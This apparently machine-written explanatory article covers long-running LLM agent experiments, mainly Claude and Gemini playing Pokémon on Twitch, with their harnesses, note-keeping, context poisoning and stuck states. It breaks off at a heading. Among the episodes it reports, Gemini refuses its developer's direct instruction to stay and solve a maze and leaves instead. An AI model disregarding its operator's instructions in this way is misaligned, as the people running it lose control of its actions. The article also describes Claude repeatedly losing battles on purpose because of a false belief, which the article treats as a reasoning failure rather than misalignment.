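# Stuck states in long-running public AI agent experiments: Pokémon streams and vending-machine businesses

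## How a language model plays a game or runs a shop for weeks

Since February 2025, several developers have let large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play Pokémon games live on the streaming site Twitch without a person controlling the game. Some of these runs have lasted hundreds of hours. Other experiments put models in charge of vending-machine businesses, some simulated and some real. In all of them the model works as an agent, which means it receives a goal and chooses its own actions for days or months. The runs became known partly for how often the agents got stuck.

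In an early example from 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not find its way out of Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of Pokémon Red, and decided to leave by losing on purpose. When every Pokémon in the player's team has fainted, the game returns the player to a Pokémon Center, a kind of hospital, which in this case was outside the cave. Claude got out this way, but it then concluded that it had found the way through and, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, deleted all its notes on the cave it still had to cross.

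The streams were preceded by Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which about 1.16 million people tried in 2014 to finish Pokémon Red by typing button commands into a chat. David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in mid-2024 to see how Claude handles very long tasks, and the stream opened in February 2025. Two freelance developers followed him. Joel Zhang started Gemini Plays Pokémon with Google's model, and Jonathan Verron started GPT Plays Pokémon with OpenAI's. Both later received some support from the laboratories, according to a January 2026 article in Mint. Much of what outsiders know about the runs comes from these developers and from viewers who watched for weeks and wrote about it, so a claim about what Claude or Gemini does in a given cave often rests on one attempt.

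### One step of the loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software to press a button. This software, called a harness, shows the model the situation, stores its notes, offers it tools and carries out its actions. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a public starter version of Hershey's code, reduces the harness to a short loop. The program captures a screenshot from an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy console), reads some facts about the game from the emulator's memory and sends both to Claude. Claude replies with an explanation and a command, and the program carries out the command and starts again.

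In one step that Engadget recorded, a wild Pokémon called Zubat attacked while Claude was walking to a tile it had chosen. Claude wrote a short paragraph in which it decided to flee to save its team's strength. After a paragraph like this, the model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the buttons to press. The harness presses the buttons, waits for the game to react and takes a new screenshot. The request and result become part of the run's history, and the next step begins. On the Gemini stream, the model can also choose at each step whether to answer directly or hand the problem to a second, more specialised instance of itself.

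The model perceives nothing between two screenshots. When a child playing the game walks the character into a tree, the child sees it stop and hears a bump. Claude gets still pictures from before and after the button press and has to work out from them that the character didn't move.

The model also retains nothing from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the interface through which programs reach Claude is stateless, so the harness must resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. The player on a stream is therefore a long series of separate calls, each with a fresh copy of the record, although it looks like one player with a continuous memory.

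A model that runs a shop goes through the same loop, and its record grows in the same way. It receives text, such as supplier emails, stock levels and its account balance, instead of a screenshot, and it has tools for ordering goods and setting prices instead of buttons.

### What the model keeps and what it loses

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window, so the record cannot grow forever. Before the history outgrows this window, the harness asks the model for a short summary of recent events and replaces the detailed history with it. This context summary lets the run continue indefinitely. ZenML's *Building and Deploying a Pokemon-Playing LLM Agent at Anthropic*, a software vendor's digest of a podcast with Hershey, reports that this happened roughly every 30 actions for Claude in early 2025. Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*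 (2025), reports roughly every 100 actions for Gemini.

Another reason to summarise, besides saving space, is that a long memory can itself keep an agent in a loop. Google's engineers reported that once Gemini's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the agent tended to repeat actions from that history and formed fewer new plans. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) singles out this finding as a lesson for developers.

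A summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote it. It might record that the exit lies to the east but not which walls the model had already tried. The model can't check the summary for mistakes afterwards, because the history it was based on is gone.

The second kind of memory is notes, which are text files outside the context window that the model writes and rereads. On the Claude stream, notes remain after every summary, and the model chooses what to put in them. Zhang's page of June 2025 still listed notes for Gemini as a tentative plan. A model can also fail to note something useful. An anonymous developer who described his own April 2025 Pokémon experiments in *Research Notes* observed that models have no real sense of time or of how hard a task was, so they often don't write down the solution to a puzzle that took them hundreds of steps.

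The quality of the notes varies widely between models. Anthropic compared two of its own models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 note files covered caterpillar Pokémon in almost the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's eight badges and kept ten files sorted into directories, including one that listed lessons from its own failures. The newer model is also better at many other things, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from the notes.

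A bad note can do more damage than a missing one. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (December 2025), by a long-time viewer of the Claude stream, compares Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. One wrong assumption in a note could ruin progress for days. In this failure, called context poisoning, a false statement enters the summary, the goals or the notes, and the model then treats it as fact.

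### Aids for seeing, finding the way and noticing mistakes

Pokémon Red draws a door or a tree with a handful of pixels, and the models of early 2025 were bad at reading such images. Much of a Pokémon harness exists to make up for that. The most common aid is an overlay of marks that the harness draws on the screenshot before the model receives it. Coordinates in the overlay let the model refer to a particular tile. On the Claude stream, the overlay also marked passable tiles in cyan and blocked ones in red.

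The harness adds text that it reads straight from the game's memory, such as the name of the current location. Hershey told Engadget that he gave Claude this access so that a misread picture would confuse it less. The location name matters because the models in the anonymous developer's tests readily invented a location when they weren't given one.

A minimap is a map that the harness fills in as the agent explores. On the Gemini stream, viewers saw it as a picture, while Gemini received a text version. Some viewers asked whether using the minimap was cheating. Zhang answered that people build maps in their heads as they play and current models cannot, though he granted that the question is a matter of opinion.

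The word "pathfinder" covers two different tools. Claude's navigation tool accepts a tile on the current screen and walks the character there. Gemini's pathfinder is a second instance of Gemini that works out a route by reasoning alone, for example by simulating a breadth-first search, which considers every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, until it reaches the target. A commenter under *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post of April 2025, pointed out that Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route across half of an explored map, but Claude's tool stopped at the edge of the screen. Claude therefore still had to work out how to get around a long wall.

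Finally, a critic is a second model instance that periodically reviews the run and advises the main model. Zhang's version, "Guidance Gemini", ran every 25 steps and reviewed the last 100 actions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, adds that its job included pointing out hallucinations, things the main model had made up. Its advice on where to go next came from its own training data, and Zhang warned that it could be wrong. The anonymous developer ran his critic at each context summary and found it helpful on balance, though it occasionally picked up a false belief from the main model and passed it on. Claude also had a critic until Hershey removed it, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (Bradshaw and an anonymous friend, 2026).

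Developers disagree about how much of this help is fair. Hershey wants to know what Claude can learn by itself and has kept his harness fairly plain. Zhang began with hand-written helpers, including one for boulder puzzles, and in later runs gave Gemini general tools to write its own. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole range with four components: the instructions to the model, its helper models, its reusable routines and its memory. The paper's minimal harness supplies only a general instruction, the picture, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic has since claimed a run with even less help, in which its model Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game by vision alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra text about the state of the game.

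### The route through Pokémon Red and Blue

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are almost the same game; a few creatures appear in only one of them. The player starts in a bedroom in Pallet Town, receives a first Pokémon from Professor Oak and sets out to collect eight badges, each from the leader of a gym. The route goes through Viridian Forest, the first gym and Mt. Moon to Cerulean City, which has the second gym and an exit that is hard to find. Further south, in Vermilion City, a ship's captain gives the player Cut, a move that removes certain small trees. One of these trees blocks the way to Erika's Gym in Celadon City, where the player earns the fourth badge. Celadon also has the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base where arrows on the floor send the player spinning across the room. Silph Co. is an office tower with many floors, and the player needs a Card Key that lies on one of them.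 In the Safari Zone, a park, the player can get Surf, for crossing water, and an item to trade for Strength, for moving boulders. In the Cinnabar Mansion, switches open some barriers and close others, and the player must get past them to find the key to the seventh gym. The eighth badge opens Victory Road, a cave in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. The player then fights four strong trainers in a row, followed by the player's rival. The order is partly free, so a player who fails at one place can often do something else first.

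### When an agent counts as stuck

A stuck state is a long stretch in which the agent keeps acting but makes no progress towards its goal, usually because it repeats a few failing strategies. An agent can spend a long time in one place without being stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps in the Safari Zone and about 8,000 outside Erika's Gym, but only the time at the gym was a stuck state. In the Safari Zone it searched area by area until it found what it needed, and each failed search narrowed down where to look. At the gym it circled the building for roughly four days, learning nothing from the extra laps, and tried to walk through walls and cut through the roof.

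An agent is stuck when it is neither making progress nor ruling anything out. Karten and colleagues have a second model review a run for similar signs, including navigation loops, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. An agent that gives up on a dungeon and wins a badge elsewhere is no longer stuck, even though the dungeon remains unsolved. In a shop, progress means selling goods and earning money, so an agent is stuck if it keeps sending messages and calling tools while sales and earnings stall.

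Zhang used a narrower term, "hard-stuck", for a situation that Gemini could not leave because of a limit in the system around it. He would improve the harness and restart the run only when Gemini was hard-stuck, and he warned viewers that he might need weeks to be sure. His caution was reasonable, since an agent that is merely unlucky can look the same to an observer.

### Hours, steps and button presses

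Reports on these runs measure time in different units, and no fixed rate converts one into another. The number of hours depends on how fast the model answers and how long it reasons. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* lists totals of 106,505 steps and 813 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish Pokémon Blue, which works out to about 131 steps an hour. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, or about 88 steps an hour. The timer and step counter on the Gemini stream were also inaccurate for roughly the first 48 hours of the first run.

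A step is one cycle in which the model receives the current state, reasons and chooses an action. How much happens in a step depends on the harness. Early in 2025, Claude often wrote a whole paragraph before a single button press. The harness for Claude Opus 4.7, the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, let it queue longer sequences, so it could walk down a corridor in one step. A viewer commenting on the victory suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than its predecessor for the same progress, although it had used far fewer steps. The viewer was guessing, but a falling step count can reflect a change in the harness as well as a better player.

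Karten and colleagues count button presses up to each milestone, which removes this distortion but introduces another, because a model that deliberates at length before every press will look efficient. They also plot progress against the money spent on the model.

Few people have repeated a run, partly because of the cost. The anonymous developer paid about $30 for 2,000 steps, enough for an average model to choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a rigorous comparison would require at least ten complete playthroughs and perhaps take a year, by which time the labs would have released new models.

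## Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon and Cerulean City, 2025

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published a chart of its models' progress in Pokémon Red. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had never left Pallet Town, where the game starts. The new model had won three badges in about 35,000 steps, the third from the gym leader Lt. Surge. GamesRadar's *An AI is trying to teach itself Pokemon Red* noted that the Twitch channel advertised this result while Claude, which had restarted the game, was walking into the fence beside the first gym.

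Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, counted three runs in the first weeks. Run 1 was hardly more than a test, Claude won two badges in Run 2, and Run 3 was still in Mt. Moon when he wrote. Other viewers leave out the test and call Runs 2 and 3 the first and second run, so accounts of the same event often number the run differently.

### The harness in early 2025

Hershey left much of the programming to Claude, including the overlay on the screenshots. Claude played a modified version of the game with added colour. It could press buttons, use the navigation tool and edit its notes. The harness read the location and the team's health from the game's memory, so Claude didn't have to open a menu to check on the team.

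After Run 2 failed, Claude received a new notes system for Run 3, made up of short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, archive and reload. According to Justis Mills, a blogger who followed the stream, Claude kept files for its strategy, its progress and its goals, and one for the area it was exploring. On entering a Pokémon Center for the first time, it might add the building's coordinates to the file on that town. When it had finished with an area, it could archive those files and open the ones for the next. This kept old detail out of the context window, but it depended on Claude correctly judging when it had finished with an area.

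The instructions also told Claude to trust its notes over its own instincts about the game. A commenter under Bradshaw's post pointed to a video in which Hershey said this was because Claude's knowledge from training often did more harm than good. The rule made sense for a model that misremembered routes, but it also meant Claude had little basis for correcting a false note.

The critic, which viewers knew as Critique Claude, helped Claude maintain its notes. One viewer believed it had specific instructions to break up loops. According to a commenter under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, earlier versions of the harness also contained hints on reading the graphics and general advice on how to play, and limited button presses and memory files to prevent mistakes.

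### Run 2: 78 hours in a cave, and a missed conversation

Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels and a few trainers, and Claude took 78 hours to get out of it in Run 2. *Research Notes* gives 69 hours, but that figure is almost certainly from Run 3, because a viewer reported 69 hours when Claude left the cave for the second time. This fits Mills's account of a little over three days in the cave on the earlier run and a little under three on the later one.

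Claude spent this time on a few failing strategies. It tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and didn't understand why nothing happened. It moved tile by tile along solid walls in search of an exit. It chose short dead ends over longer paths that led out. Writing the failures down did not help much. One viewer saw a note in which Claude had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" that there was no way through the eastern wall, but Claude still tried the wall whenever it came into view.

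The same viewer noticed that Claude preferred places its notes mentioned often. On one occasion it reached a ladder it had rarely seen, then immediately turned around to check whether a ladder it had seen hundreds of times led anywhere. Someone exploring a maze should favor the unfamiliar places instead. The notes mention a place often because the agent keeps going there, and if those mentions make the place look important, the agent goes there again.

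Run 2 did get out of Mt. Moon, and it ended in Cerulean City. To continue south, the player must first visit Bill, a character who lives outside the city. Claude never worked this out. It walked in circles, entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. One viewer wrote that by the end Claude's notes consisted almost entirely of false statements about its progress and how to get further, and that it kept returning to the city's southern wall. This was context poisoning on a large scale. Claude could learn from the wall that there was no opening at that spot, but not that it needed to talk to someone elsewhere.

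The stream's administrator remarked that some runs are just cursed and let viewers vote on a reset. The run ended at about 35,000 steps. Bradshaw also wrote that Claude had reached Vermilion City, which is hard to reconcile with the missed visit to Bill, since Vermilion lies beyond the exit that Claude couldn't find.

A friend of Bradshaw's who had watched much of the stream thought that pressing random buttons would in some ways have worked better, because a random player would at least not have repeated itself. The friend also said that random play had once finished the game. Commenters showed that this was wrong, since even programs that play far better than chance struggle to leave the first town. Bradshaw corrected the claim and kept a narrower one, that Claude would have done better with more exploratory moves and fewer carefully reasoned ones.

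### The blackout strategy

In Run 3, about 25 hours after Claude entered Mt. Moon, its whole team fainted in a battle, which players call a blackout. The game returned the character to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on the near side of the mountain, but Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It deleted its notes on the route through the cave and added Mt. Moon to its list of completed goals.

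Engadget later presented the fainting as a trick Claude devised to escape the cave. Bradshaw and Mills, who both wrote during the run, describe the first blackout as an ordinary defeat. In their account, Claude first formed the false belief and then lost on purpose because of it.

The region's layout made the mistake harder to notice. The roads on both sides of Mt. Moon are part of Route 4. Claude had correctly learned in training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so when it was on the near side, it expected to be able to walk to the city without entering the cave. The harness supplied the location name to keep Claude from getting confused, but that would not have helped here because the name is the same on both sides.

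From then on, Claude repeated one cycle. It bumped along the walls outside the cave, looking for the path to Cerulean, until it wandered into Mt. Moon. Because it thought it had already crossed the mountain, it concluded that it had gone backwards. It then let all its Pokémon faint, which was the quickest way out, woke up in the Pokémon Center, celebrated, and returned to the walls. It saved this method in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", which it used in preference to all its other files. Mills counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row. Another viewer noticed that some of them came when Claude was already well on its way to the real exit.

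Claude got feedback at every stage of this cycle, but it could explain all of it without giving up the belief. When it lost on purpose, it woke up in the Pokémon Center, as it had predicted. A failed search along the wall ruled out only that spot. Finding itself in the cave again was the best evidence that something was wrong, but Claude had an explanation for that too. It regarded its imaginary route, from Route 4 to Route 3 and back to a northern part of Route 4, as already verified, and the notes that might have contradicted its account were gone.

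The critic should have caught the error, but at first it made things worse by telling Claude that it had definitely beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to go straight to Cerulean City. Presumably the critic was working from the same record as the main model, which wrongly listed the cave as a completed goal and could easily have led it to the same false conclusion.

Some viewers found it ominous that a model would sacrifice its own team and called the behaviour misalignment, meaning the model was pursuing something other than what its developers wanted. Mills disagreed and compared it to greedy hill-climbing, a search method that always takes the step that looks best from its current position and so can get stuck on top of a small hill, unable to reach a higher one. Mills's explanation seems better, since Claude was trying to reach Cerulean City the whole time.

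One viewer put the chances that Claude would question the belief at "basically zero". Claude left the loop with help from the critic, which detected in a later review that Claude was going in circles. Claude then decided to go through the cave after all. It arrived in Cerulean City after about 69 hours in and around Mt. Moon, so the blackout phase lasted at most 44 hours. In an update, Mills judged that the new notes had helped exploration a little and also made the blackout strategy possible. Each system had only one run, so the difference between 78 and 69 hours could equally be due to chance.

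### The house marked "explored" and the jump down the ledge

The way south out of Cerulean City goes through a building called the Trashed House. The player enters at the front, leaves through the back and follows a path towards Route 5. Claude went into the house, never looked at the back half, and marked it in its notes as "explored". It then failed for days to find the exit from the city.

In *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, Landymore watched Claude look for the entrance to Route 5 by ruling out one location after another, repeating that it needed to find a "gatehouse". Elimination is a sensible method unless the searcher rules out the right answer, and Claude had ruled out the house it needed to go through. Checking more walls and shops gave it no new information about that house. The harness didn't record which parts of a room Claude had seen, so Claude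 couldn't check whether a place it called "explored" really was. Landymore also mistakenly thought that Claude needed to cut down some trees to reach the route, but the player only receives Cut in Vermilion City, further south.

Claude got through the house after dozens of hours in the city. Van der Velde wrote in *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* that Claude then saw a character outside the gym and jumped down a ledge to talk to him. Players cannot climb back up ledges in Pokémon, so Claude was in the city again. It had almost certainly spoken to this character before.

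Claude's mistake was thinking the conversation was worth the detour. It probably had no record of having had it already, and the game gives no warning before a jump that can't be undone. Afterwards the screen showed an ordinary city street, with no sign that Claude had lost the result of dozens of hours of searching. While van der Velde was writing, Claude stood next to the way out of a garden behind the houses, thought for a few moments, and walked west towards the river until a barrier stopped it. Van der Velde suggested that a frustrated human would start walking into walls, which would have worked, because the exit was in the back of a house. Claude did walk into walls for hours at a time on this stream, but frustration didn't make it try them systematically.

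In another Cerulean episode, Claude decided that the city's gym was the Trashed House and that the location name read from the game's memory, which was correct, must be a mistake. It also confused another character with Misty, the gym leader. It had not talked to Misty and believed that it was missing some other step needed for the badge.

Claude also got stuck in Vermilion City, where it needed days to find the S.S. Anne, the ship whose captain gives the player the move Cut. A character had told it to walk "up the gangplank", so it noted that it should press up near the ship, although the way on board was down. On the ship, it mistook several passengers for the captain and talked to them for hours, trying to get the move.

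### More than 100 returns by DIG

By late April 2025 Claude was in Mt. Moon again. It now had a Pokémon called Diglett that knew DIG, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Claude would enter Mt. Moon, lose its way, use DIG to get back to the start and enter again. According to *Research Notes*, this had happened more than 100 times.

No viewer recorded a single false statement behind this loop comparable to "cleared Mt. Moon". Claude seems to have assumed that starting over would work better than continuing from where it was. A commenter under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* described the same habit in several Claude models, which use DIG when they get confused and desperate. Starting over is reasonable for a player who remembers the last attempt, but Claude had to rely on its notes and a summary of recent events, so it probably lost much of what it had learned about the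 cave along with its position.

The feedback reinforced the mistake in this case too. DIG always worked, and it ended an unpleasant situation at once. The harm came only later, when Claude had to find its way through the same passages again, and by then little connected that trouble with the decision to leave. One failed attempt would not have shown that the plan was bad, and a hundred would have shown it only to an agent that was counting them.

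### Earlier and later Claude models

Hershey didn't regard all this as a failure. He told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier models. He said it would still act on a guess for hours, but earlier models would have continued more or less forever. He had tried the game with each major Claude release since the autumn of 2024, so he could compare the models better than any viewer, though he was giving an impression rather than a measurement. The public runs partly support him. The blackout strategy ended, but only after the critic stepped in, and in Run 2 Claude never gave up its false beliefs about the game.

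The next four models to play on the stream were Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that they took less time to reach the point where Claude had been stuck, but then got stuck there too. Claude failed for months at the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym. A commenter under Bradshaw's post thought that Sonnet 4.5 was doing worse than Opus 4.1, the release before it.

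Mt. Moon and Erika's Gym may be different kinds of obstacle. An agent that wanders through Mt. Moon for long enough will probably find the right ladder by accident, and a better model relies less on luck. To enter Erika's Gym, the player has to recognise the one tree that can be cut down. Claude 3.7 had already had trouble with such trees. *Research Notes* blamed poor vision for the failure of the run that kept returning by DIG, because Claude could continue only by cutting down a certain tree, which it couldn't tell from the ordinary trees around it. If the same weakness kept the later models out of the gym, persistence would have helped little there, and a model could improve in other ways without getting further in the story.

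### Would a child have done better?

Bradshaw summed up the stream by saying that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. Run 3 had taken about 12,000 steps in its first 48 hours. At that rate, he calculated, the 35,000 steps on Anthropic's chart came to roughly 140 hours for three badges. He wrote that the average human finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

Sam Marks, an AI researcher, agreed with the description of Claude's play but thought that Bradshaw was far too confident about people. At eight or nine, Marks had been unable to leave the first room of Pokémon Red, just like Claude 3.0 Sonnet. The player has to stand on the carpet and press down, which the screen doesn't make obvious. So many children had the same problem that the developers made the carpet stick out in a later remake. Marks quoted others who remembered being similarly confused. One had mistaken the exit of Viridian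 Forest for a wall. Another had lost all his Pokémon at Mt. Moon, assumed that the game was over and deleted his saved file. He had misread a blackout, as Claude did, with results at least as bad.

Marks argued more broadly that people get past such obstacles with help. They ask someone new to the problem or search the internet, and he said that without this he would have to give up most of his own work. A child can cry until a parent helps, but Claude had nobody to ask on the stream. The friend Bradshaw quoted guessed that Claude would have been ten times further through the game if a human had given it some guidance perhaps once an hour.

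The 26-hour average comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players enter their own completion times. A commenter objected that it covers only keen players who finished the game and bothered to report it, and doubted that even half of all Pokémon players ever finish. Bradshaw conceded the bias but called it the most objective number he could find, and said it was close to his own time as a child. He added that Claude resembles a keen player, since it never quits and has read a great deal about the game. That is a fair reply about motivation, but the average still leaves out everyone who tried hard and failed.

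Bradshaw's stronger argument was that people also get confused in Pokémon Red but are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. He thought a six-year-old who played for as long and as persistently as Claude would do much better. Another commenter had played a Pokémon game as a child without understanding English, pressing buttons to see what they did, and was sure they had needed fewer actions than Claude. This commenter wrote that after about five similar defeats, a person begins to suspect that something is wrong. Claude lost at least eight battles on purpose without beginning to suspect this. A third commenter doubted that a lack of internet access was what kept Claude in Mt. Moon for more than 50 hours, though Marks expected access to help substantially.

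One commenter wished for a recording of a six-year-old playing alone as a reference point, but nobody in the discussion had one, so the argument rested largely on childhood memories. Marks later conceded that he would have had little to complain about if Bradshaw had written "worse than a 9 year old". He also proposed judging Claude's memory, vision, and ability to plan and manage goals separately. He guessed that its planning might be as good as a human's, and that what looked worse than a six-year-old's was its memory, especially for things it had seen.

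## Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Blue, 2025

In the same spring, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got through Mt. Moon, Cerulean City and the rest of an almost identical game. Joel Zhang began streaming it on 28 March 2025, and on 2 May, after 813 hours and about 106,500 steps, Gemini became champion of Pokémon Blue. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory. Gemini often got stuck along the way, and Zhang rebuilt parts of the harness to get it moving again. *Gemini 2.5* describes the failures and names several of them.

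### Two completed runs

Zhang used the first run to develop his harness in public. He wanted to know how little of the picture he had to translate into text for Gemini to finish the game, and he changed the software whenever Gemini ran into difficulty. The step total is probably too low, by six or seven thousand at the run's average pace. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Zhang corrected the stream's timer for the missing first 48 hours but not its step counter, because nobody knew how many steps it had missed.

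For the second run Zhang stopped changing the harness. He started on 17 May and restarted on 22 May so that viewers could watch Gemini next to a new Claude run that began that day. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run, although it took a harder route through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave where the player pushes boulders through holes to block water currents. Google's engineers thought this was probably the hardest dungeon in the game. In the first run Gemini had reached the next town another way.

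The improved harness may not account for the whole saving. The second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and different instructions, and luck matters a great deal in this game. Each visit to the Safari Zone costs 500 units of the game's money and ends after 500 paces. Gemini needed 17 visits to get both Surf and Strength in the first run and 5 in the second. At least one failure in the first run happened because Gemini's bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed, not because it couldn't find the way.

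### What Gemini received instead of a picture

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well on standard vision tests but had trouble reading a Game Boy screen. Zhang's harness therefore read the necessary information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text. When he removed the images completely at one point, Gemini played about as well as before, so for most purposes it was playing a text game. Claude's mistakes in Cerulean City often began with a misread image. Gemini had fewer chances to make that kind of mistake, and its worst stuck states came from false beliefs and bad plans.

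The most important text was the map. It listed each tile Gemini had explored with its coordinates, its type (ground, water, a tree that can be cut, a floor arrow), any door or ladder, and the number of times Gemini had visited. Unexplored tiles were missing, and Gemini's instructions were to explore. With a record like this, Claude could have found out that it had never looked at the back half of the Trashed House. The map helped less once it was complete. Zhang let the stream continue after the victory, and a viewer reported that Gemini was lost in Mt. Moon again, apparently because no blank areas were left to guide it in the right direction.

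Gemini also kept a list of goals: a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one, plus others for exploration, preparation, team composition and what to do if a plan failed. Besides the usual summary every 100 steps, the harness had Gemini compress its existing summaries every 1,000 steps. By the last week, Gemini therefore had only a summary of summaries of the first week.

Zhang also considered giving Guidance Gemini, the critic, a walkthrough of the game but decided this would be unfair. Its advice therefore relied on whatever the model had learned in training.

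### How the pathfinder worked

A breadth-first search spreads outwards from the start in waves and requires careful record-keeping. The searcher marks the starting tile 0 and every open tile next to it 1. Every unmarked open tile next to a 1 becomes a 2, and so on. For each tile, the searcher also notes which neighbour led to it. Once the search reaches the target, the searcher follows these notes back to the start to find the route. All tiles five moves away are marked before any tile six moves away, so no route is shorter than the first one found.

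An ordinary program can run a breadth-first search in a fraction of a second without mistakes. Gemini's pathfinder had to keep track of every wave of the search in its own reasoning, and its instructions told it to check the finished route against the map. Accounts differ on whether Zhang prescribed the method. An automatic message on the Twitch channel described it as a simulated breadth-first search. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* presents that as one option among several, and Google's engineers wrote that the prompt left the algorithm open.

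The pathfinder worked surprisingly well. It often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 50 moves, in extreme cases 150. When the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash played with the same harness, it could not find routes of similar length, often missed simpler ones, and needed more steps to reach the same points in the game. This comparison is the best evidence in the Google report that the harness alone did not win the game.

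### What Zhang changed during the first run

On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, arrow tiles send the player sliding. The staircase Gemini needed looked close, to the south, but the only way there was a long detour. Google's engineers call this a "topological trap". They saw Gemini fall into such traps elsewhere, including the maze on Route 13, where only the narrow upper passage leads through, and a boulder puzzle in Victory Road. An agent that always moves nearer to the goal will end up at the same dead end every time, much like the hill-climber to which Mills compared Claude.

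Zhang first directly instructed Gemini to stay on the floor and solve the maze, but Gemini refused and left. On 14 April he added the pathfinder, and Gemini used it to solve the maze. The tool probably helped because it had to produce the whole route before Gemini took a step, so a route that ended at a wall was useless, however close it came to the staircase. Google's engineers found that it could solve this floor in one attempt as long as the context was not too long.

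A second change in the same building concerned the Lift Key, which opens the way to the boss. To get it from a Rocket Grunt, a member of the gang, the player has to talk to him twice, and Zhang told Gemini this. He called the double conversation a bug, which the developers fixed in the later Pokémon Yellow, and said the hint was the only specific one he ever gave. The bug can easily mislead an agent that keeps records, because a character who has been beaten and spoken to looks finished, just as the Trashed House looked "explored" to Claude.

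The other changes were somewhere between a tool and a hint. When Zhang noticed that Gemini invented connections between the floors of a building, he edited the instructions to discourage it from planning routes across several floors. In Victory Road, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles by itself and then slowed down. Zhang gave it a second helper, the boulder puzzle strategist. This was another instance of Gemini, prompted with a description of how boulders move and what a valid solution looks like. Gemini wrote most of both helpers' prompts, but only when Zhang asked it to.

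### The search for the TEA

Gemini decided at several points that it needed an item called TEA, which does not exist in Pokémon Red and Blue, and it spent many hours searching for the item or trying to give it to a guard. In Red and Blue, the guard is thirsty and blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. He wants TEA only in the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen.

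The belief came from training. Texts about the original games and the remakes describe the same towns and almost the same story, so a model that has read both can easily combine them. The way the harness stored information explains what happened next, though *Gemini 2.5* describes the process only in general terms and does not reproduce the goals from this episode. Once "find the TEA" is on the goal list, nothing distinguishes it from a goal that Gemini learned from a character in the game. The model sees the list at every step and acts on it. After 100 steps of searching, the summary naturally records that the agent is looking for the TEA. The critic reads that summary and has the same muddled knowledge from training, so it is poorly placed to notice the mistake. *Gemini 2.5* lists both goal-setting and Guidance Gemini as common sources of such fixations.

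In the worst cases of context poisoning, the false statement was in both the goals and the summary, so correcting one left it in the other, and undoing it could take a very long time. Gemini also began to try things that made no sense to a person watching, such as walking into a house and out again in case a guard had moved.

Gemini saw little evidence against its belief. The guard turned it away every time, as he would have if it still had to find the TEA, and each failed search showed only that the TEA was not in that building. To discover the mistake, Gemini had to buy a lemonade, which the belief gave it no reason to do. It must have done so eventually, since nobody gets past the guard without a drink.

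Poisoned contexts also led Gemini to use the blackout strategy that Claude had used at Mt. Moon, losing half its money each time. Because two models from different companies, with different harnesses, adopted the same bad strategy, it is hard to attribute it to either the Claude model or Hershey's notes system alone.

For the second run, the instructions told Gemini to act as someone who had never played the game and to disregard what it knew about events, items and the places where Pokémon appear. Google's engineers thought this had at least partly worked, because Gemini avoided several of the earlier hallucinations. They also suspected that it had made Gemini worse in a few critical places where correct knowledge would have helped. For example, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes much of Gemini's early lead over Claude to one memorised fact, that a tree on the east side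 of Cerulean City can be cut down to continue the journey. An agent cannot tell which of its memories belong to the right game, so an instruction to ignore them all discards the correct ones too.

The persistence that kept Gemini looking for the TEA was useful when the goal was good. In another run, Gemini lost to Misty, the Cerulean City gym leader, whose Water-type Pokémon were strong against its Fire-type. It spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which are strong against Water types, then came back and won. The story did not advance for most of that day, and an observer watching only the badge count would have thought Gemini was stuck.

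### "Panic"

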